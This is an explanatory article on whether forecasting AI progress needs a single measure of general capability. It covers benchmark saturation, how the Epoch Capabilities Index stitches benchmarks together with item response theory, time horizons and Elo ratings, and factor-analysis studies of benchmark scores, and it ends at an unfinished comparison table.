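# Does forecasting AI progress need a single measure of general capability?

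## What is the argument that forecasting needs a measure of general capability?

AI researchers track progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Since every model is tested on the same tasks, people can compare models by their scores, and with a few years of scores they can draw a trend and extend it. But once the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation, and it usually happens within a few years. Anyone who wants to follow AI progress for longer has to change benchmarks.

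Many forecasters handle the change with a single quantity, "general capability". They suppose that an AI model has more or less of it and that the model's scores on many different tasks reflect how much. General capability is a latent variable, meaning one that people can't observe and instead infer from the pattern of scores. Psychologists call a supposed quantity of this sort, such as intelligence, a "construct", hence the term "general capability construct". Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes a prominent attempt to measure it called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

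### A benchmark from launch to ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly models can saturate a hard benchmark. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, typically by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into a question with a checkable answer. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is right and zero otherwise.

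When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). All models had solved a combined total of three problems across all their runs, and Epoch AI warned on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

The scores then rose in steps. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, in a run where eight of the 48 private problems hit connection errors (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). GPT-5.2 Pro solved fifteen problems, or 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

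Then, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*. So part of the rise from 38% to 83% comes from the change in the test. If no model could earn credit on any of the nineteen faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old set was 62%. Some of the nineteen may have been answerable anyway, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the rise came from better models. Epoch AI had also changed the test conditions once before, in November 2025, when it let models use ten times as much text for thinking.

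In September 2026 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, fourteen months after its launch. A successor was ready in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which gave five models 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra was therefore at the ceiling of one mathematics test and near the floor of the next, which could not rank the other four models at all.

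### The argument in steps

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, supply most of the pieces of the argument. In premise form it goes:

1. Forecasts of AI progress over several years need a series of results longer than the useful life of a benchmark.
2. A score on one benchmark has no direct equivalent on another.
3. A common scale for two benchmarks assumes that there is something both of them measure.
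4. So forecasting needs a general capability construct.

Premise 1 is sound for long-range forecasts, since Ho and colleagues estimate that most benchmarks last only years or even months. It matters less for short-range forecasts, because a forecaster can predict next spring's scores on a new benchmark by extending that benchmark's own curve. A longer-lasting measure would also avoid this problem. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

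Premise 2 is hard to dispute after the case of Astra, where 97.6% and 3% describe the same model. A plainer problem is that most models have not been tested on the same benchmarks. The data of Ho and colleagues cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but include scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about one in five.

The argument depends most on premise 3, but that premise doesn't establish the conclusion. Two mathematics benchmarks plausibly share mathematical skill. A mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark may share the ability to reason consistently over many steps, and a coding benchmark may share something else with a test of computer use. Overlaps like these could connect every benchmark to every other without there being any one thing that they all measure. The conclusion that forecasting needs a measure of "general" capability therefore requires a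 further assumption, that the overlap is the same across all benchmarks, which is an empirical claim about how scores vary. If that claim is false, a forecaster could still keep separate scales for mathematics, coding and vision, and premises 1 to 3 wouldn't rule this out.

### What forecasters want it for

The basic job of a general capability measure is to stitch benchmarks together, which means placing benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale by using the models that took more than one of them. Ho and colleagues argue that this is necessary because each benchmark separates models only within its own range. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better, and the high settings of o1 and o3 would both likely ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A stitched scale covers all the ranges at once, and it ranks the benchmarks as well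 as the models.

Such a scale lets a forecaster compare models from distant generations. On the paper's scale, which is not the ECI's, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and o1-mini falls about halfway between them. A general index also allows quick comparisons between rival companies' models, though the result can differ slightly from one index to another. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trails it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index.

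The third use is extrapolation. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that rate continued for three years from the time of writing, the best models would gain another 1.65 units by October 2028, three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or accelerate if AI systems speed up AI research.

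### Three readings of "needs"

The conclusion that forecasting "needs" the construct can mean at least three things, and they do not cost the same.

It may mean only that forecasters need an **ordering**, a way to tell which of two models is more capable even if the two never took the same test. This reading requires premises 1 and 2, but only a weak version of premise 3, that models keep roughly the same order from one benchmark to another. A forecaster can use an ordering and release dates to work out how many months one company trails another, because this only requires finding the date when the follower caught up. But an ordering doesn't measure how fast models are improving, so it can't show whether progress is accelerating.

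That requires a **numerical index**, in which the distances between scores matter as well as their order. The case for an index depends on all three premises, the further claim that the overlap is general, and a constant unit, which the list leaves out. "0.55 units a year" is a usable trend only if the rule that turns scores into units stays the same as new benchmarks replace old ones. Strictly, comparing rates of progress requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Using an index doesn't require any assumption about what goes on inside the models, because one number per model could summarise the scores well even if a dozen separate skills produced them, provided that the skills rose together.

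The most demanding reading is that forecasters need a **real ability**, some property of the models that produces their scores. Premise 3 then has to be literally true of all the benchmarks together. This stronger assumption is useful because, if one property produces the scores, forecasters have reason to expect it to affect tasks that no benchmark covers, including most paid work. With an index, they can rely only on its past correlations. But the argument alone can't show that such a property exists, because forecasters' need for an assumption is not evidence that it is true.

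### What its users claim, and the charge against them

The people who build these scales mostly keep to a single index. Ho and colleagues' index assumes that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities. They write that this is "of course not the case, but we opt for it nevertheless". Their main reason was simplicity, since hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would give informative results. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the work calls the single number "over-simplified" but adds that "it does a lot".

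The case for the index therefore rests on its results, some of which are stronger evidence than others. Ho and colleagues report that their ranking of models matches users' experience, but this is weak support because published benchmark scores probably influence users' impressions. A stronger check compares the index with the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the eighteen single benchmarks with enough data. This is evidence that the index is a useful summary, but it does not yet show that forecasters need such an index.

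Critics can answer that forecasters adopt the construct of general capability without examining it, because it conveniently joins many short curves into one long line, and then treat features of that line as facts about AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the most detailed case of this kind. He roughly accepts the ordering of models, since one that scores higher is probably better at whatever the test was about. But he doesn't accept the distances between them, which he thinks come from the curve that the modellers chose for converting scores into capability. He adds that designers pick tasks that separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the thing they measure. He advises forecasters to "deflate to specifics". For example, a person worried about AI and cybersecurity should look at incidents, insurance premiums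 and dedicated cyber tests instead of general capability.

It is unfair to call the modellers' use of a single number "unexamined". Ho and colleagues discuss its limits in their paper, and Lewis thanks one of them, Denain, for comments on his drafts. A reader replied under Lewis's essay that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. The word better describes how other people reuse the charts. Lewis says that people use the ECI and time-horizon graphs to summarize AI in general, perhaps more often than the researchers who made them would like.

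### Tests for the construct

Since its defenders rest their case on results, the construct has to pass tests of performance. There are four that matter for forecasting.

1. **It fits the scores that went into it.** For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the model of Ho and colleagues accounts on average for 71% of the variation, and for those with more than 40 scores, 81%. This is the easiest test. The model has one adjustable number for each of the 179 AI models and two for each of the 38 benchmarks, so some 255 numbers to fit 1,324 scores.
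2. **It predicts new scores.** From a model's results on some benchmarks, the index should give its result on a benchmark it has not taken, and from past models it should give the results of later ones.
3. **Its unit stays stable.** A mere change of labels does no harm. GPT-5 has 2.65 on the paper's scale and 150 on the ECI, and that matters as little as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The harm comes if the gap between two old models grows or shrinks relative to other gaps because someone has added a benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out a route by which this could happen: if one split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about double in the fit, although no model had answered a single new question.
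4. **It beats forecasts made without it.** The rival may be quite simple. For predictions about one particular benchmark, Ho and colleagues concede in a footnote, it may be better to extend that benchmark's own data when differences between skills matter. An index could fit well, predict well and keep its unit, and still do no better than such a rival. Forecasters might then go on using it because it is cheap and handy, but they would not need it.

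## How are successive benchmarks joined into one scale?

The ECI uses item response theory (IRT), a method borrowed from school exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that IRT lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, even if some exams were harder than others. It estimates each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together, from one table of results. Epoch AI treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

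### The equation

The ECI rests on one equation, which Ho and colleagues set out in the founding paper:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The left side is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, which determines how sharply the score rises with capability.

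Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Statisticians call a curve used this way a link function. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, x is 0 and the model should score 50%. The function gives 73% at x = 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. Values below zero mirror these, so it gives 27% at −1.

Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve to relate scores to capability because it is simple. They assumed that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability and levels off where the benchmark is too hard or too easy, and they used the curve to smooth the transitions. They also note that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape when plotted against time or training computation.

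Two equally difficult benchmarks can have different slopes, meaning that scores rise faster with capability on one than on the other. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. According to Epoch AI, a model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty.

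### Two benchmarks by hand

Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 0 and slope 1. Model X scores 88% on A and 27% on a harder benchmark, B. Model Y scores 73% on B but was not tested on A. The aim is to place Y on the same scale as X.

1. X's score on A gives its capability. Since σ(2) is 88%, X stands at 2.
2. X's score on B says something about B. Since σ(−1) is 27%, α_B × (2 − D_B) must equal −1.
3. Y's score on B then places Y. Since σ(1) is 73%, α_B × (C_Y − D_B) must equal 1.

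The answer depends on B's slope:

| | If B's slope is 1 | If B's slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of B | 3 | 2.5 |
| Capability of Y | 4 | 3 |
| Y's lead over X | 2 | 1 |

Y's lead over X is 2 divided by B's slope. Y is ahead for any positive slope, but the size of its lead is unknown because nobody has measured the slope yet. Halving the slope would double the lead.

X's score alone can't determine that number because step 2 is one equation with two unknowns, B's difficulty and B's slope. A harder benchmark with a gentle slope and an easier one with a steep slope can both give X a score of 27%. Y's score doesn't help because it adds another unknown, Y's capability.

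Testing a second model on both benchmarks would help determine B's slope. If model Z scores 95% on A, its capability is 3. Z should then score 50% on B if B's slope is 1, and 73% if it is 2, so we can use Z's result on B to choose between the two columns. This only works if Z differs from X in capability, since another model with 88% on A and 27% on B would only repeat the equation we already have.

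The result is also sensitive to small errors in scores near a benchmark's ceiling. Suppose Z scores 73% on B, so that B's slope is 2 and Y stands at 3. If Z had scored 97% on A instead of 95%, Z would stand at about 3.5, B's slope would fall to about 1.3, and Y would also rise by half a unit to 3.5, even though Y never took A. In the middle of A's curve, a difference of two percentage points corresponds to less than a tenth of a unit.

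### Fitting every score at once

With hundreds of noisy scores, no set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes satisfies all the equations exactly. Ho and colleagues therefore use the method of least squares, looking for the set that makes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to reduce that sum. This usually takes a few seconds.

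The fit also includes a penalty, with a strength of 0.1, that grows with the squares of the fitted numbers. This technique, called regularization, discourages extreme values. Without this or a similar constraint, a model that got every question right would have no finite capability estimate, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Even the best fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so the modellers have to choose both. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the differences between capability and difficulty enter the equation. Dividing every capability and difficulty by two and doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, but any other benchmark would have worked as well.

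Epoch AI ran a handful of the founding paper's benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), with the same set-up for each model. It collected the other scores from outside sources, where the prompts and the software around the model can differ from one test to the next. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they wanted more overlap to link the benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation. This matters for forecasting because it means the modellers didn't build in a steady rise over time.

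### The index today

For the published ECI, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw numbers to fit its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Claude) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Claude)

Matching the two scales at Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81 in the paper) and GPT-5 (2.65) makes one unit on the paper's scale equal to about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 then converts to 125, close to the 125.7 in an early Epoch AI table. The match is looser for o3, which converts to 146.7 but has 144.3 in the table. The conversion is approximate because the table comes from a separate fit to 1,123 scores and the two sources use different settings of GPT-5.

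Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. Its staff page *Alexander Barry* dates the change to November 2026. The equation is the same, but the fit now returns a range of plausible values for each capability instead of one best value. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range along with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval, because they define the scale and every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

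The new version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data, and the expected scatter shrinks towards the ends of the curve. At an expected score of 90%, the scatter is 60% as large as at 50%. To be included, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas before any four scores were enough. Scores outside that range don't count towards the four because they give little information about a model's position on the scale, but the fit still uses them for models that qualify.

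Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, but that count predates the switch. When Epoch AI adds a benchmark or a model, it refits everything, and it warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results. In the example above, if testing Z changes the estimate of B's slope, the estimate of Y's capability changes too, even though nobody has retested Y.

### Human working time as the measure of difficulty

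The ECI infers difficulty from the models' own scores. For the time horizon, METR uses human working time instead and looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If t is the human working time and h is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of completing the task is:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

This is the same curve as before, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t = 0 and the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms, it should complete 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. With a slope of 2, its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and it reaches 80% on tasks of 30 minutes. A model's horizon is therefore much shorter at an 80% success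 rate than at 50%, and the difference depends on the slope.

Because a task's difficulty is measured by how long people take to complete it, two models can be placed on the same scale without taking any of the same tasks. If one model took only short tasks and another only long ones, each would still have a horizon in minutes. The scale's zero and unit also aren't arbitrary. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's announcement of the index, points out that "50% success on software tasks that take an expert two hours" has a specific meaning, while a score on an abstract scale is useful only for comparisons.

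In exchange, METR has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, which isn't always true. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds human test-takers to a table of model scores. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and on a visual test of everyday physics, and close to chance on questions like those in GPQA. Many models show the opposite pattern. This suggests that human effort would poorly predict difficulty for AI in a suite that mixed puzzles with science questions, though the table contains scores rather than working times. METR estimated its measure on software tasks, where the problem is probably smaller. But we can't infer from a horizon measured on software how long a task the same model could handle in law or biology.

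The logarithmic scale is also an assumption. It treats every doubling as equal progress, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which chess players use, do without a measure of difficulty altogether. On leaderboards such as LMArena, people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The ratings are the numbers that best account for the votes:

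P(X beats Y) = σ(R_X − R_Y)

Here R_X and R_Y are the two models' ratings. Chess federations use the same method but multiply the ratings by a constant to get numbers in the thousands. A model with a lead of 1 should win 73% of its comparisons, and a model with a lead of 2 should win 88%. Elo connects models through chains of opponents. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, X should beat Z 88% of the time, even if X and Z have never been compared directly.

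That prediction fails if X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X, because no set of ratings can describe such a cycle. Elo also requires the voters and their questions to stay much the same, since a model that wins on casual questions may lose once programmers make up a larger share of the voters.

An Elo gap between two competitors tells you the chance that one will beat the other. Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts this but argues that the meaning doesn't extend beyond beating others. If your chance of outscoring a classmate in a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, you have made two equal gains in Elo, but not necessarily two equal gains in mathematical ability.

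Ho and colleagues see two advantages in their method. It reuses existing results, whereas Elo needs a steady supply of human votes, and it ranks benchmarks as well as models. They compare this to chess puzzles, which have their own Elo ratings. In the ECI, the benchmark is in effect the model's opponent. Elo ratings don't combine easily with benchmark scores, though. Epoch AI left Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena out of the ECI because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

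| | ECI | Time horizon | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is tested against | whole benchmarks | single tasks | other models |
| Difficulty comes from | the models' scores | human working time | no separate difficulty |
| Models become comparable through | shared benchmarks | tasks with known human times | shared opponents |
| What a gap means | nothing on its own | a ratio of working times | a chance of winning |
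| Main assumption | benchmarks rank models alike | longer for people means harder for AI | wins don't go in circles |

Even so, the scales can agree. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons, in minutes, roughly follow exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability on the paper's scale. By that formula, GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to about four minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. METR's tasks were not among the benchmarks used to fit the scale, so the agreement was not built in.

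### Weak points in the construction

Easy and hard benchmarks have the fewest models in common, which makes it difficult to place them on one scale. Epoch AI's early table includes three mathematics tests: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. No model in the table took both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Only five took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second. At such high and low scores, a small error in a score means a large error in estimated capability. The full index also links the tests through other subjects, so it doesn't depend on those five models alone. But a link through another subject helps only if the models rank the same way in that subject.

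More data won't necessarily fix this, because testers lose interest in saturated benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses more benchmarks than Epoch AI does and counts each setting of a model as a separate test-taker. Only 6% of the cells in its table contain a score, which is about six scores per test-taker. The eight benchmarks that best define its group of older question-answering tests have no results from models released after mid-2024. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it left out models from before 2023 because it had so few scores for them that the estimates could have been misleading.

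New benchmarks are hard to place for the opposite reason, because almost every model still scores near the floor. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. Epoch AI puts Astra at 166 on the ECI. Its 3% would imply a difficulty of about 183 for the Erdős test if the test had ARC-AGI's slope, and about 210 if it had WeirdML's. That 27-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the other four scores barely narrow it. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

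The curve also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, which they often don't. Random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can keep a perfect model well below 100%, as they may have done on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4. If the fit doesn't allow for such a ceiling, the missing points make the benchmark appear very hard.

Another weakness of the ECI is that it uses only the average score on each benchmark, whereas IRT normally uses the result on each question. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one number replaces some 16,000 answers. Two models that each score 50% look identical, even if one solved exactly the questions that the other missed. Results on individual questions would reveal such differences and show whether models tend to solve the same questions first. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks have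 no published results on individual questions, and they preferred to cover more benchmarks.

Averaging also makes the result depend on what counts as one benchmark. The least-squares fit gives a score on MMLU the same weight as a score on a test with a few dozen questions, so splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. Suppose one model's score on benchmark A implies a capability of 1 and its score on B implies 2, while a rival's scores imply the reverse. If the fit were a simple average, both models would get 1.5. If B were then split into two halves, and each model did as well on each half as on the whole, the first model would rise to 1.67 and the rival would fall to 1.33.

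The split matters only because the two models have different strengths. If every benchmark gave a model the same capability estimate, counting one twice would not change that estimate. So the less the models fit a single dimension, the more their positions on the scale depend on how Epoch AI groups its questions. The Bayesian version can give less weight to a noisy benchmark, but it still treats the two halves of a split benchmark as separate evidence. Ho and colleagues would like to fit the scale to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. That would remove the effect of arbitrary splits, but someone would still have to decide how many questions to include from each subject.

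### What stitching needs and what it assumes

Putting two benchmarks on one scale requires models tested on both, or a chain of other models and benchmarks that connects them. If nothing connected the old benchmarks to the new ones, shifting all the new benchmarks and their models up or down the scale by the same amount would not change any predicted score. The program would still produce a number for every model, but the new group's position relative to the old one would depend on the regularization penalty or the Bayesian prior rather than on test results.

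Joining benchmarks also requires them to rank models in roughly the same order. If the models that do better on benchmark A do worse on benchmark B, no single set of capability values can fit both, assuming higher capability means a higher score. This happened when the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to fit people and models on one scale. It had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, and it then moved to four scales. Benchmarks are more consistent when they rank only AI models. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* attributes the success of the ECI to the high correlations between benchmark scores, even across subjects that seem unrelated.

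Both requirements concern results that people can check. The equation also assumes that a single dimension describes all models, including those that never took the same tests. In the worked example, Y never took A, but its place on the scale implies that it would score 98% on A if B's slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 2. Y might instead be a specialist that does well on B and badly on A. The scores in the example can't rule this out, and the only way to find out is to run Y on A.

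The distances between models also depend on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. Suppose someone stretched the upper part of the scale, so that a model at 4 moved to 5 while models at 3 and below stayed put, and bent each benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores and the order of the models would not change, but recent progress would look faster. The ECI rules out such a stretch by requiring a logistic curve for every benchmark.

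## How far do benchmark scores vary along one dimension?

A single scale of capability requires benchmarks to rank models alike, and whether they do is an empirical question. Psychologists asked a similar question about people first. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). Researchers now apply methods that grew out of his work to AI models.

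### What "variance explained" means

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The variance of a column measures how much its scores differ from model to model. Analysts usually rescale the columns to have equal variance, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the analysis.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, called the first component. If it explains 75% of the variance, 75% of the variation in the scores could be reproduced from each model's value on that component alone. The second component explains as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

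If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, and there are K benchmarks, the first component's share is:

share = r + (1 − r)/K

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance with four benchmarks and 51% with forty. So a study with fewer benchmarks will report a higher percentage even if its benchmarks are no more strongly correlated. When the correlations differ between pairs, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest share that the first component can have.

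Factor analysis is closely related to PCA. It splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes noise, and then looks for factors that account for the shared part. A factor is general if it accounts for most of the shared variance and all the benchmarks depend on it in the same direction.

Every table of scores has a first component, even if the numbers are random, so analysts need a rule for deciding which components to keep. Many use parallel analysis, which compares the real table with hundreds of random tables of the same size. They keep the first component if it is larger than the first component of 95% of the random tables, then test the second against the random tables' second components, and so on until one fails. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave rather than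 how well they score, used 500 random tables. A component that passes is larger than chance would normally produce, but the test doesn't show what produced it.

### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models, many of them from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. They used the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors, and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next word, 31%) and reasoning (17%). Together the three explained 82% of the variance. The fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models, but a second method sorted most of the tasks into similar groups.

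Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A single score per model would hide this difference.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They found a general factor across twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Results were very similar in two larger samples from which they removed duplicates less strictly.

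Later papers disagree about how much of the variance this general factor explains. Krakauer reports about 66%, while *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports 85% for the same 591 models. The 85% seems to come from an earlier version of the paper that used a different sample, so 66% is the safer figure. Both are higher than the 40 to 50% of variance in test performance that the general factor usually explains in people, according to Ilić and Gignac.

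Much of the apparent contradiction between three factors in one study and a general factor in the other comes from how the two teams present their results. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which means they moved some of the explained variance from the first factor to the others so that each factor matched a recognisable group of tasks. The correlation between two tasks in their data averaged 0.56, so by the formula above an unrotated first component would explain at least 58% of the variance. Their comprehension and reasoning factors also correlate at 0.51, so a more general factor could underlie both.

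### Results on newer models

Epoch AI took the simplest approach, looking only at rank correlations between benchmarks. These compare the order of the models rather than their scores, which bunch together when a benchmark is nearly saturated. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark from another category as to its rank on one from the same category.

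These are medians over many pairs, and the correlation for a single pair can be based on as few as five models. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on the scores behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, as one would expect from a measure of general capability.

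The second component is statistically weak, and was borderline in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and to FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham thought models with high values looked good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized this as a description of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness", and he thinks it fits what people know of the priorities of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

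*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the clearest evidence for a single dimension. The paper analyses the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark depended strongly on it.

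Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected the broadest set of benchmarks. Their table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of its cells contain a score. To find out how many dimensions it has, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest error. On the first, all 133 benchmarks had weights with the same sign. The second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models at its coding end were Claude models, and difficult mathematics was at the opposite end, as in Burnham's analysis. But web search, an agentic task, was also at the mathematics end, so this can't be quite the same "Claudiness".

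They then built a predictor called BenchPress, which fills in a model's missing scores from its known ones. When they hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden ones with a median error of about 4.6 percentage points. It put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart. This supports the modest claim that benchmarks rank models similarly. But BenchPress uses three numbers for each model, an average level and the two factors, so these results don't test whether a single number would be enough.

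A stricter test used 27 newly released models. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten makes ten of the 21 errors zero, so the median is the smallest of the other eleven. The fall from 9.2 to 2.6 therefore overstates how much the extra scores help.

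Other analysts keep more dimensions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but that parallel analysis supports keeping up to three. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statistical models with one to twelve dimensions and selects the one with four. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 language models and 44 tasks, splits what earlier studies called "language understanding" into several skills, including one for long documents.

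### Why the figures disagree

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first component or factor | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
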